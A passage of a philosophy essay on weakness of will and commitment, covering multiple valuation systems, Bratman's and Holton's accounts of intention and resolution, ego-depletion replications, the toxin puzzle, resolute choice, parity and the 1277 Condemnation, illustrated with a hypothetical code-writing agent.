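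The formula also fails to explain some familiar cases of temptation. On The Brains Blog, Nora Heinzelmann discusses the experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. Some children start to wait and then eat the one. But two marshmallows become more valuable as the wait gets shorter, so the formula implies that any child who starts waiting should continue. Heinzelmann mentions more complicated models that include the child's uncertainty or bodily impulses. Like classical economic theory, the formula also assigns a person only one ranking of options at a time, so it cannot represent someone choosing against their present judgement.

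### Three ways of assigning value

Ainslie attributes all this to "a single economic mechanism", in which discounted rewards compete on one scale. In *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018), the philosopher Julia Haas argues instead that a person can have more than one ranking at once, because the brain has at least three systems for assigning value. Each of these systems has a counterpart in reinforcement learning.

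- **The hardwired system** makes us approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. It can learn which signals predict them, but it takes no account of what approaching or withdrawing would achieve.
- **The habitual system** stores a value for each action in each familiar situation. It learns these values from results, as Q-learning does.
- **The deliberative system** works out where each action would lead, like a chess player following a tree of possible moves, and compares the rewards along the branches. Experimenters usually call it "goal-directed".

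Deliberation can use new information at once, but searching a large tree is slow and prone to error. Looking up a stored value takes almost no effort, but the value may be out of date. Suppose the code agent has both systems, and one program in fifty had a fault on its last project. Its stored value for submitting is then 8.8, just above the 8 for testing. On its new project, one program in five has a fault. Its deliberative system immediately calculates that submitting is worth −2. Its habitual system learns from results, and with a step size of 0.01 the stored value will, on average, fall below 8 only after eight submissions.

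To explain which system controls the agent in the meantime, Haas adopts a 2005 proposal by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan. Each system estimates how accurate its predictions are likely to be, and the one with the highest estimate takes control. Deliberation tends to take control in unfamiliar situations, and habit in familiar ones. A 2014 brain-imaging study found regions at the front of the brain that seem to compare the two systems' reliability. But in her doctoral dissertation, *Weakness of Will* (2014), Haas calls this arbitration a "gray box", meaning that her theory needs such a mechanism but nobody yet knows quite how it works.

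On this proposal, the system that seems most accurate takes control, even if another system predicts more value. The code agent's habit has a long record of success, so it may take control while the deliberative system still values submitting at −2. Haas assumes that a person's better judgement comes from the deliberative system. If so, an agent can judge that testing is better and still submit.

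Haas explains Davidson's man in bed in this way. Years of brushing his teeth every night have given the act a high stored value, so he gets up to do it even though he has worked out that tonight he would do better to stay in bed. She expects this kind of weakness to correct itself, because after one or two bad nights the stored value would fall and he would stay in bed.

The hardwired system can interfere too. A very attractive or frightening option near the top of the decision tree can make a person stop considering the other branches. Haas calls this pruning, and she thinks it explains how Austin took his second helping so calmly. A reflex can also block an action directly, as when someone means to help a child in a park but a snake on the path stops her.

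### What the experiments found

The evidence for separating habit from deliberation comes mainly from outcome devaluation. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food. They then made the food unattractive, by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing it with something that made them ill, and watched whether the rats would still press. Experimenters withhold the food during such tests so that the animals can't learn from the new results of pressing. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with long training carried on.

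A rat that presses a lever because it expects food and wants it should stop when it no longer wants the food, but a rat that relies on a stored value for pressing should continue as before until further presses have lowered that value.

Dickinson and colleagues also changed the effect of pressing. They trained rats for 4 or 12 sessions to press two levers for food pellets, then began delivering a sugar solution at random times. Pressing one of the levers now prevented the delivery. The rats with 4 sessions pressed that lever less and less, while the rats with 12 sessions kept pressing it and lost the sugar. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar result in people, who after enough training kept pressing for M&Ms even when they had eaten so many that they no longer enjoyed them.

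Haas's dissertation cites brain damage as further evidence. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex or the dorsomedial striatum can't act in a goal-directed way, while damage to a different part of the striatum prevents them from forming habits. To isolate the hardwired system, F. D. Sheffield gave dogs food after a tone but withheld it whenever they salivated at the tone. After more than 800 pairings the dogs were still salivating, so they lost most of the food.

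These are good reasons to think an action can persist when the agent no longer wants its outcome. However, an agent acts against its better judgement only if it has that judgement when it acts, and devaluation experiments don't test whether it does. The rats may have had no view about whether pressing was worthwhile, and the people may not have been thinking about it.

One of Haas's own examples has the same problem. The neuroscientist David Redish was visiting a city where he used to work. While driving to the house where he was staying, he turned towards his old home instead and noticed only when he reached the street. Haas counts this as weakness of will. Zina Ward, another contributor to The Brains Blog, describes a driver who sets out for a friend's party but heads for work on autopilot, and she calls this absent-mindedness. That seems a better description of Redish's mistake too, so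 Haas needs a further condition to distinguish weakness of will from inattention.

Quentin Huys and colleagues tested pruning in 2012 with a planning game. Participants moved between six squares, each with two exits, and had two to eight moves to collect as much money as they could. Some moves brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. Avoiding these moves did not change earnings in the group with the 140 loss, but lowered them in the other two groups.

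In the best-fitting of the four models the researchers compared, people gave up on a branch when they met a large loss and were also drawn to squares that had brought high rewards before. About 40% of participants accepted a small loss on their final move, apparently because the same move had led to a large gain when they had another move left.

This result is better evidence for the narrow claim than for weakness of will. Someone who stops searching when a branch begins with a loss of 70 never finds out that it leads to a gain of 140. They have made a faulty computation rather than rejected a branch they judged better. Haas replies that people can still see the bad consequences of the branch they are left with, and that they may be conscious of options that their decision systems have dropped. Both are possible, but the game recorded only people's moves, not what they thought best.

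Haas also applies pruning to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the basic version, 26 of 40 participants gave another person what they believed was the strongest electric shock, many while sweating and trembling. Haas suggests that the prospect of confronting the experimenter was so unpleasant that participants no longer considered refusing. In a variation, two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, and 19 of 20 participants stopped. This fits her explanation, but participants may instead have taken the disagreement as a sign that they were right to stop.

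A 2011 experiment by Huys and colleagues comes closer to the evidence Haas's theory requires. Participants learned, by winning or losing 20 cents at a time, whether to move a cursor towards or away from mushrooms. Separately, they learned that some patterns went with gains and others with losses. The researchers then put these patterns behind the mushrooms, where they had no bearing on the right response. Attractive patterns made people less likely to withdraw, even when withdrawing was the right response, and unpleasant ones made them less likely to approach. Haas thinks the participants probably knew the correct response. If so, the value they attached to the irrelevant patterns changed their actions without changing their judgment of what was best.

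### Whether a failure of arbitration is an error about value

A defender of the wide claim can welcome much of this, because Haas's habitual system computes an estimate of value, whereas the strength of a desire, in Mele's account, need not be one. The code agent's stored 8.8 is a wrong estimate of what submitting is worth. Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine cells support the idea that brains keep such estimates, because the cells fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive. So the defender can say that the agent submitted because it relied too much on a wrong estimate, and even the narrow claim might cover that.

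However, the agent may not have relied on habit too much. Suppose habit picks the better action in 99 familiar situations out of 100, and deliberation, which is slower and more error-prone, picks it in 95. If the agent has no way to tell which situation is the exception, it does best to leave control with habit every time. One choice in a hundred will then be bad, although, as Haas puts it, nothing "breaks down" when this happens.

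The wide claim still holds here because the stored value is wrong. But it no longer implies that the agent misjudged its options, since its deliberative system reached the right answer. Better deliberation would not have changed the choice. Fixing the agent requires correcting the stored value or changing how control passes between the systems.

The hardwired system is a more serious problem for the defender. It estimates how good or bad a situation is, but not what approaching or withdrawing would achieve. Sheffield's dogs didn't overestimate the value of salivating, because the response didn't depend on any such estimate. The dogs aren't a counterexample to a claim about choices, since salivating isn't a choice. In the mushroom task, however, moving the cursor was a choice, and a fixed link between attractive things and approach seems to have helped determine what people chose.

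That link does not seem to involve calculation. A defender of the wide claim could call it a valuation that evolution built in, since approaching attractive things is usually useful. But then any fixed tendency that has usually been useful would count as a valuation, and the claim would risk becoming true by definition.

### Whose better judgement loses

If an agent is only a set of systems, a critic may ask whose better judgement it violates when it submits instead of testing. Its deliberative system valued testing more than submitting, while its habitual system did the reverse. If the agent is its deliberative system, another system overpowered it, which sounds like compulsion. If the agent is all of its systems together, it is unclear why one system's output should count as the agent's judgement.

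Haas answers the first worry by pointing out that a person's habits are their own, so someone acting from habit has no reason to feel unfree. On the second, she says only that connecting judgement with deliberation is plausible. One could add that the deliberative system's conclusion is the one a person can state, defend and use in planning. This is a fair reason to call it the person's judgement, though it doesn't show that the judgement should prevail. Davidson himself later suggested, in 1982, that weakness of will requires a mind with two partly independent departments.

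Ward raises a related difficulty. Philosophers usually think weakness of will is irrational, and some require any explanation of it to preserve that irrationality. If weakness of will is an ordinary by-product of how several systems share control, it may not seem irrational. Haas accepts this consequence, but she may not have to. A committee can adopt two contradictory resolutions even though every member voted sensibly. In the same way, a person's action can conflict with their judgement even though each system worked as it should.

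Ward also worries that the theory seems to advise people to deliberate more, since it holds that weakness occurs when deliberation loses control. But someone who wants to eat vegetarian food does better to read only the vegetarian part of the menu than to think hard about every dish. Haas's theory can allow for this, because it doesn't imply that more deliberation is the best remedy. A person can deliberate once, in advance, and arrange matters so that habit leads to the same choice.

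If the winning system takes full control, self-control also has limits. In a later paper, *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas argues that people always act on whichever desire is strongest once arbitration is complete, and can't resist it at that moment. They can still control very strong desires, especially if they understand how arbitration works and use it to their advantage.

Chandra Sripada disagrees. On The Brains Blog, he argues that we need a separate will, which normally follows judgement but doesn't have to, and which can hold back an appetite. His evidence comes from research on cognitive control, such as the Stroop task, in which people might see the word "red" in green ink and have to name the ink colour. But in the theory he relies on, the brain decides whether to exert control by unconsciously estimating whether the benefits are worth the effort. The will he describes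 therefore depends on another calculation, so someone who thinks that all bad choices are miscalculations could easily accept it.

### Doubts about the systems

The psychologist Agnes Moors doubts that habits explain much of what people do. In *Towards a goal-directed account of weak-willed behavior* (2020), she argues that pursuing goals is the main cause of both good and bad choices. A smoker who values health may also want relief from stress, and a cigarette is much more likely to bring relief now than one day's abstinence is to prevent a disease. Some smokers also overestimate how bad withdrawal would be. She thinks weak-willed behaviour either serves a goal the person hasn't recognised or comes from mistakes about values and probabilities. This is close to the view that every bad choice is an error about value.

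Moors points out that in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people in the laboratory. In studies of animals seeking drugs, habits show up mainly when the animal has only one action and one reward available, and they soon disappear once the devalued reward returns. Devaluation tests can also mislead. People under stress may keep eating when they are full, which looks like habit, but they may be eating to feel less stressed. Tricomi's participants might likewise have kept pressing because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

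Moors thinks the Stroop task, too, involves only two competing goals, to read the word and to name the ink color. Sripada has a good answer. After two hundred trials, people still feel the pull to read the word, although they know it is the wrong response. But if the experimenter tells them to stop naming the ink color and do something else, they switch at once. It is hard to see why one goal should be so much harder to drop than the other if the same kind of process underlies both.

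Neil Levy questions whether there is anything for Haas to explain. He thinks people who seem to act against their judgement have changed their minds. Unexpected signs of a reward make the world seem better than predicted, and the brain can remove the mismatch by adopting the judgement that one should take the reward. People may say afterwards that they knew at the time they shouldn't, but Levy doubts that we have good enough access to our own minds to know this. His doubt undermines the usual evidence for weakness of will, though it doesn't show that people changed their judgement in every case.

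Even if habits are common, they may not involve values. Kevin Miller and colleagues argued in 2019 that the system with stored values is, like deliberation, a kind of goal-directed choice, and that habits are separate. Moors describes a habit as a link from a situation to a response, with no representation of the outcome. The code agent might then submit because it has submitted many times before, without any stored estimate of what submitting is worth. If so, a defender of the wide claim could not attribute the bad choice to the 8.8. Devaluation experiments don't resolve this, because a rat with an outdated value for pressing the lever and a rat with no value for it would both keep pressing.

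## The view that intentions and commitments are not calculations

People often decide what to do long before they do it. If an agent's beliefs and valuations at the moment of action determine what it does, an earlier decision matters only by affecting those beliefs or valuations. Michael Bratman thinks this account leaves out most of what decisions are for.

Suppose the code agent decides on Monday to test its program on Thursday. Bratman's (1987) planning theory treats this intention as part of a partial plan, partial because the agent hasn't yet decided which tests to run or on which machine. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) says that such plans settle questions about the future, raise the problem of how to carry them out, and filter the possible solutions. The code agent now has to find a machine for Thursday. It also stops considering jobs that would keep it busy that day,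 even some it would otherwise have found attractive.

A desire does none of this. There is nothing wrong with an agent wanting to test on Thursday and also wanting to spend Thursday on something else. But the agent goes wrong if it intends to do both and knows that it can do only one. It also goes wrong if it intends to test, knows that it must book a machine first, and never books one. So intentions have norms of their own, and an agent can violate them even if all its estimates of value are correct.

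Agents also tend not to reconsider their intentions. An agent that reconsidered every decision whenever it had a spare moment would get little done, and nobody could rely on it. In 1988 Bratman and two colleagues turned this idea into a design for programs with limited time to reason. By default, such a program ignores options that conflict with its plans, but a separate component can make it consider an especially important one.

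On Bratman's theory, an intention mainly affects which questions the agent treats as open. He objects to the view that an intention works by adding a reason in favour of the intended act, because people could then give themselves a reason to do anything, however foolish, just by deciding to do it, which he calls bootstrapping.

### Resolutions and will-power

A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, imagines a man who is convinced he should give up meat but goes on eating it. Holton would call him weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop, but not if he cheerfully admits he never intended to, though he acts against his better judgement either way.

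According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), Holton claimed in 1999 that the central cases of weakness of will are failures to act on one's intentions, not actions against one's better judgement. *What in the world is weakness of will?* accepts the distinction but calls it rash to claim that only failure to act on one's intentions matches the ordinary notion. The two usually occur together, so it would not be surprising if ordinary speakers had both in mind.

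Holton's main question is how anyone keeps a resolution. A smoker may want to quit soon but, whenever someone offers her a cigarette, want it more than she wants to refuse. One cigarette will do little harm, and she can still quit afterwards. If she always acts on her strongest desire, she will never quit.

Someone who thinks that only beliefs and desires move people can explain why a smoker resists a cigarette by saying she has a strong desire to be resolute. Or they can say she believes that she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette and never will if she doesn't. But that belief is doubtful, since many people quit only after several attempts, so on the second explanation a false belief may lead her to the better choice. Holton's main objection is that both explanations treat keeping a resolution as a stronger desire overcoming a weaker one, when it usually feels like a struggle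 that takes effort.

Holton thinks the effort of keeping a resolution goes into refusing to reconsider it. The smoker can't just forget her resolution, because she might then light a cigarette automatically. She has to remember it without reconsidering whether to keep it. Holton thinks she can do this, even though trying not to think of something tends to bring it to mind. He points out that revising a resolution takes several steps, like a long multiplication, which people can easily refrain from working through.

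Walter Mischel and colleagues, who ran the marshmallow experiment, found in similar tests with cookies that children gave in sooner if they could see either the one cookie or the two they would get for waiting. Among those who held out, some quietly repeated that they were waiting for two cookies, and many sang, made faces or covered their eyes. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies led children to reconsider waiting. This is plausible, though seeing a cookie may also simply have made them want it more.

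Liberman (2016) explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, analyses a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and a higher-order one that protects the first from the shifts in judgement that temptation often causes. So Holton can agree with Neil Levy that people who give in have often changed their minds. He would add that their mistake was to reopen the question, and that by the time they judged a cigarette, say, worth having, it was too late for a better calculation to help.

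Holton also argues that will-power is a faculty separate from the strength of a person's desires and intentions. Reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are tired, anxious or depressed, and these states seem to threaten all of a person's resolutions at once. Bad moods make dieters eat more but tend to make other people eat less, which suggests that the mood weakens the resolution rather than strengthening the appetite. His most striking evidence came from experiments that seemed to show that will-power tires like a muscle.

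### Whether will-power runs out

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of the available chocolates gave up sooner on a set of unsolvable puzzles. Psychologists call this effect ego depletion. A 2010 meta-analysis, which combined the published experiments, found an average effect of $d = 0.62$, where $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

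Later replications found a much smaller effect. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* reports that 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people in 2016, using a procedure they had registered in advance, and found an effect size of only 0.04. Defenders of the theory objected that the tasks were not typical of research on depletion.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to answer this objection by asking experts on depletion to propose suitable tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. In some laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page, and half of them then had to break that habit and follow a complicated rule about neighbouring vowels. The researchers then measured how long and how often all participants tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible to trace. In the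 other laboratories, participants wrote a story, half of them without using the letters A or N. Everyone then answered questions such as how many seeds are in a watermelon.

The effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30, the researchers' compromise between the earlier findings. Participants did find the depleting tasks harder and more frustrating, so the tasks can't simply have been too easy. The researchers excluded about 30% of participants under rules they had set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

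*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) was a little more favourable to the theory. Twelve laboratories with 1,775 participants found a statistically significant effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Excluding people who might have answered at random raised it to 0.16. Even then, a depleted person would do worse than someone in the control group only about 55% of the time.

So depletion, if it is real, is far weaker in the laboratory than it seemed when Holton relied on it, though he had warned that the research was recent and open to other interpretations. The replications don't affect his definition of weakness, and he had pointed out that the depletion experiments didn't test whether will-power works by blocking reconsideration. Crossing out letters for a few minutes is also rather unlike resisting cigarettes for a month. But his argument for a separate faculty has lost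 much of its support. The findings about mood and relapse remain, and someone who rejects the faculty can explain them by saying tiredness makes most resolutions weaker.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money and is free to change her mind. The money will be in her account hours before the time for drinking.

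She would gladly suffer for a day to become a millionaire, but she soon sees that she won't have to, because drinking can't affect the money once it has arrived or failed to arrive. If she expects to reason like this tomorrow, she doesn't intend to drink. She might plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, but then she intends at most to have the intention to drink.

The agreement bars her from giving herself another reason to drink, for example by signing a contract that gives all her money to a political party she dislikes unless she drinks. It also rules out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. She hopes to find evidence that only people who drink get the money, but learns that nobody has received the offer before. Shortly before midnight, she grits her teeth and repeats that she will drink the toxin.

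Kavka thinks this won't earn her the money, because an intention is a disposition to act that depends on one's reasons for acting, not a command to oneself. The money gives her a strong reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He compares intentions with beliefs, which people also can't adopt just because someone offers to pay them.

It is less clear whether she can't form the intention at all or merely can't form it rationally. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes these possibilities and points out that hypnosis might give a person an intention they couldn't rationally form. Kavka's contract has to forbid hypnosis, which suggests he thinks it might work.

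The puzzle still arises when the scanner is imperfect. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner 2024) analyses a version with a lie detector and cites estimates that present methods are right 70% to 80% of the time. Suppose a scanner is right 75% of the time whether or not she has the intention, and she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. If she intends to drink and does so, she can expect $0.75 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 740{,}000$ dollars. If she doesn't intend to drink, she can expect 250,000 dollars. The plan to drink is much better, but when the afternoon comes she will still be $10,000 better off if she doesn't drink.

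### Three ways of choosing over time

Temptation raises a similar problem in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever it is time to pay in.

A small decision tree shows what such a person could do. It uses the rewards from the discussion of hyperbolic discounting, which were 50 units on a given day or 100 units three days later. Ten days before the 50 is due, the person can give up 1 unit to remove the 50 from the later choice, or leave both rewards available. If both are still available when the 50 is due, the person either takes it or waits for the 100.

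As before, the person prefers the 100 when the 50 is ten days away, valuing the 100 at 7.1 and the 50 at 4.5. Once the 50 is due, the person prefers it, valuing it at 50 and the 100 at 25.

| Way of choosing | Ten days ahead | When the 50 is due | Value as judged ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: follows present preference | leaves both available | takes the 50 | 4.5 |
| Sophisticated: plans around later choices | pays 1 to remove the 50 | has to wait for the 100 | 7.1 − 1 = 6.1 |
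| Resolute: makes a plan and keeps it | leaves both available | waits for the 100 | 7.1 |

The myopic chooser expects to wait but doesn't. The sophisticated chooser predicts this and plans around their later self's behaviour. Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, thought a person could do better by keeping to the plan, since the resolute chooser gets the 100 and saves the unit.

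The resolute chooser's advantage grows with the number of units it takes to remove the temptation. If it takes more than about 2.6, the sophisticated chooser won't remove it and gets the 50, as the myopic chooser does, while the resolute chooser still gets the 100.

Critics object that when the 50 is due, the resolute chooser gives it up for something they value at only 25 at that moment. The chooser made the plan ten days ago, and the critics argue that taking the 50 now can't harm that earlier self, whose preferences are in the past. The critics can agree that people benefit from being disposed to keep such plans, but they deny that this makes it rational to keep this one. Similarly, a reputation for violent revenge might be useful even if no particular act of revenge is sensible.

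There is also some doubt about how a resolute chooser sticks to a plan. If making the plan changes their preferences, so that they want to wait when the time comes, they are doing what they prefer. If it doesn't, they act against their present preference, and McClennen has to explain why that is not irrational. Holton's account suggests a third possibility, that they never compare the two rewards again.

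David Gauthier defended resolute choice, and a resolute chooser in the toxin case would intend to drink, collect the million and then drink. MacIntosh (2022) describes Gauthier's condition that an agent must not carry out an intention if they expect to end up worse off than if they had never formed it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. But suppose someone threatens to blow up a bridge that they need themselves, and the threat fails. Carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made it, so they should not have formed the intention.

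In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) distinguishes the toxin from ordinary temptation by asking how the person will feel afterwards. Someone who waits for the 100 will be glad they did, and someone who takes the 50 will probably regret it. But a woman who has the million and doesn't drink the toxin will have nothing to regret that evening. So Bratman thinks it can be rational to keep a resolution against temptation, even if one now prefers to give in, but irrational to drink the toxin.

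This agrees with what most people would say about the two cases, but it gives up the million. It also depends on which feelings count. If the 50 were a wonderful evening that the person remembered fondly for years, they might not regret it, even though they had good reasons for planning to wait.

Holton distinguishes between reconsidering the intention to drink and then revising it. If the woman reopens the question after receiving the money, he thinks the only rational answer is not to drink. But it might have been rational not to reopen it. He imagines a world where a perverse god gives people the necessities of life only if they intend to undergo pointless suffering later. Parents there would bring up their children not to reconsider such intentions, and Holton thinks this habit would be rational. Nobody gets toxin offers in ordinary life, so nobody has had the chance to acquire the habit,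 and a woman who is wondering whether to reconsider has already started to do so.

Agreements provide a more realistic example. A farmer offers to help with his neighbour's harvest this week if the neighbour helps with the farmer's harvest next week. By next week, the neighbour will already have had the help he wanted. If the farmer expects him to reconsider then and stay at home, the farmer won't help this week, and both will be worse off. They both do better if the farmer knows that the neighbour is someone who wouldn't reconsider.

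### Choices that calculation leaves open

In the cases so far, a commitment conflicts with what the agent would choose by recalculating. But people also make decisions when calculation gives no single answer. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton thinks we often decide without judging any option best. We may be indifferent between the options, be unable to compare them, or have no time to work out which is better.

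Buridan's ass is an imaginary donkey that starves between two equally good and equally distant piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Under expected utility theory, staying put is a mistake because the donkey values eating from either pile much more than starving. The theory permits it to eat from either pile but gives it no way to choose between them.

In their 1977 article "Picking and Choosing", Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this sort of selection picking, and distinguished it from choosing, where a person selects an option because they prefer it. A shopper who wants a can of soup from a shelf of identical cans has no reason to take one over another, but takes one without difficulty. The shopper could pick just as well by using a random number, without the self-moving will to which a medieval voluntarist might attribute picking.

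It would also do as well over time. Suppose the code agent has two testing tools, each worth 8, and picks one at random. After it spends 1 unit of effort setting up the first tool, finishing with that tool is still worth 8 more, while switching is worth only 7 because the second tool would take another unit to set up. Since the effort has broken the tie, the agent will keep to the first tool without needing a resolution.

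In some choices of this kind, neither option is better, but the two aren't equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course, and thinks neither is better. If they were exactly equal, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course. Kay doesn't think it would, so the two aren't equal.

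One explanation is that Kay can't compare them at all. Ruth Chang thinks such options can be comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two very different artists can both be great without being equally great and without either being greater, yet it would be strange to say that nobody can compare them. If Chang is right, giving each option a single number for its value misrepresents the choice, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

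Chang has also argued that designers of AI systems should allow for parity and not assume that one option must always be better than the other or equally good. She thinks a system should be able to recognise such hard choices, and that a human should help settle them. Suppose a hospital uses a program to recommend either a treatment that offers a longer life or one that offers a more comfortable life. If the program gives each treatment a score, it will nearly always recommend one over the other, even if the difference between the scores means nothing.

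A random tie-break is less satisfactory when options are on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports John Broome's example of Abraham, who must decide whether to obey God's command to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that neither obeying nor saving Isaac is better, and that the two aren't equally good. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he could reasonably turn back. But by then he has damaged Isaac's trust, so setting out and turning back is definitely worse than never setting out.

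If Abraham tosses a fair coin at each stage, he stays at home half the time, turns back a quarter of the time and goes through with the sacrifice a quarter of the time. If he instead made a single random selection at the start, with a three in four chance of staying at home, and kept to it, the chance of the sacrifice would be the same but he would never set out and turn back. So a random selection can partly replace a commitment, but only if something then makes him keep to the result. Unlike the cost of setting up a testing tool, the damage to Isaac's trust doesn't make him keep to it, because turning back is still neither better nor worse than going on.

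Chang thinks a commitment can do more than this. She argues that when options are on a par, people can give themselves a new reason to pursue one by committing to it. Kay may commit herself to painting and so come to care more about the course, which she wouldn't do just by tossing a coin. This looks like the bootstrapping that Bratman rejects, but it seems less objectionable because Kay's other reasons already permit both options. Her commitment adds a reason for one of them and doesn't make a foolish option reasonable.

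### Whether intentions are stored calculations

The simplest way to reduce intentions to other mental states is to treat them as beliefs and desires. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff, 2022) discusses Robert Audi's account, on which someone who forms an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than they want to do anything else. This account easily handles the toxin puzzle. The woman wants the money, but her desire to drink the toxin is no stronger than her desire not to, so she can't intend to drink it. The account does less well with Holton's smoker, who seems to keep her resolution while wanting the cigarette more.

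A reducer can also treat an intention as the stored result of a calculation. The code agent works out on Monday that it should test on Thursday, and stores the answer so that it needn't work it out again. Suppose reconsidering takes time worth 0.5, the plan has a one in twenty chance of now being wrong, and correcting it would gain 4. Reconsidering then gains 0.2 on average, which is less than the time is worth, so the agent should keep to the plan. This explains much of what Bratman says about stability. It also explains why the agent should reconsider when it gets important news, since the plan is then more likely to be wrong.

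But an agent that stores results only to save effort won't win the million. Once the money has arrived, its stored decision to drink is out of date, and recalculating takes a moment and avoids a day of illness. The agent will therefore recalculate, and the scanner will detect at midnight that it is disposed to do so. A defender of the reduction may accept this, because the theory correctly predicts that a rational person will find the intention hard to form.

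A more ambitious defender of the reduction can say that an agent calculates the expected value of whole policies, not just of single acts. With the imperfect scanner, the policy of intending to drink and then drinking is worth 740,000 dollars, while not drinking is worth 250,000, so the agent should adopt the first policy. By the same reasoning, an agent should keep their side of a bargain and make a single random selection between options on a par.

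For a learned agent, it matters how training selects the policy. Suppose an agent faces the toxin offer thousands of times, the money is worth 100 and the illness −10, and the scanner pays with a probability equal to the agent's probability of drinking. An agent that drinks nine times in ten then averages $0.9 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 10 = 81$, and one that drinks one time in ten averages 9. A process that compared whole agents and kept the one with the higher average would therefore favour the agent that drinks more often.

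The policy-based method REINFORCE would do the opposite, because it learns from differences between attempts by the same agent. The scanner has already paid or not before the agent acts, so attempts in which the agent drinks score 10 less on average than those in which it doesn't. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to drink, and the payments gradually stop. Both procedures favour whatever earns more reward, but only the comparison between whole agents credits the policy of drinking with the payments it brings.

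An agent with the profitable policy still has to drink the toxin. By then it knows the money is safe, and it dislikes being ill, so a fresh calculation would favour not drinking. The reducer can explain where the policy came from, but that explanation gives no reason why drinking is now the better act. If the agent makes the fresh calculation and drinks anyway, it acts against its present evaluation, much like the agent that computes −2 and 8 and submits. If it never makes the calculation, a defender of the narrow claim could call the omission a faulty computation, but would then have to accept that the agent earned the million because of that fault.

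The defender could reply that drinking was not a bad choice, because it belonged to the best policy. This reply is reasonable and makes commitment much less mysterious, but it changes what the narrow claim is about. A bad choice would then be one that departs from the policy with the highest expected value, and an agent could make one by correctly calculating that it would be better off not drinking.

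## The medieval case for a will that can reject the intellect's judgement

Holton's smoker keeps her resolution by refusing to reopen the question. Some medieval theologians thought people can do something more radical and choose against a judgement they still hold. On their view, a man can conclude, after deliberating, that he should leave his neighbour's tools alone and still take them, without changing his mind and without passion clouding his judgement. If people can choose this way, the wide claim is false.

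### What the bishop of Paris condemned

In January 1277, Pope John XXI wrote to Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, telling him to investigate rumours of heresy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*. On 7 March, Tempier banned 219 theses. In the Latin text, *Opiniones ducentae undeviginti Sigeri de Brabantia, Boetii de Dacia aliorumque* (under his Latin name, Stephanus), he complains that scholars in the faculty of arts called things true according to philosophy but not according to the Catholic faith. Tempier excommunicated anyone who had taught the theses or listened to them, unless they came forward within seven days.

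Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts 16 propositions about the will and its freedom, many of which make the will depend on the intellect. These are some of the banned theses, with their original numbers (some modern editions rearrange the list):

- Article 130: "If reason is right, the will is right too."
- Article 158: "After a conclusion about what to do, the will does not remain free."
- Article 159: "A man's will is necessitated by his knowledge, like the appetite of a beast."
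- Article 163: "The will necessarily pursues what is firmly held by reason."
- Article 164: In everything he does, a man follows his appetite, "and always the greater one".
- Article 208: "Of two goods put forward, the stronger moves more strongly."

Article 158 adds that the law punishes people only to correct their ignorance and to teach others. This should appeal to anyone who agrees with Socrates, because if every wrongdoer has made a mistake, punishment can only be a kind of lesson. Tempier's stated objection to article 130 is that if knowledge were enough to make the will right, people wouldn't need God's grace, and denying that need was the error of the heretic Pelagius.

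Articles 164 and 208 come close to the claim that people maximise. Tempier calls 208 an error "unless" it concerns only the good that does the moving, and 164 an error if "greater" means greater in moving power. He seems to allow that the better option attracts people more strongly, but to deny that they always choose the option that attracts them most.

Historians disagree about whether Tempier was aiming at Aquinas, who had died three years earlier and taught theology, not arts. Williams thinks Aquinas arguably taught article 163. Hoffmann (2020) writes in *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism* that the Church censured intellectualist theses, among others, in 1270 and twice in 1277.

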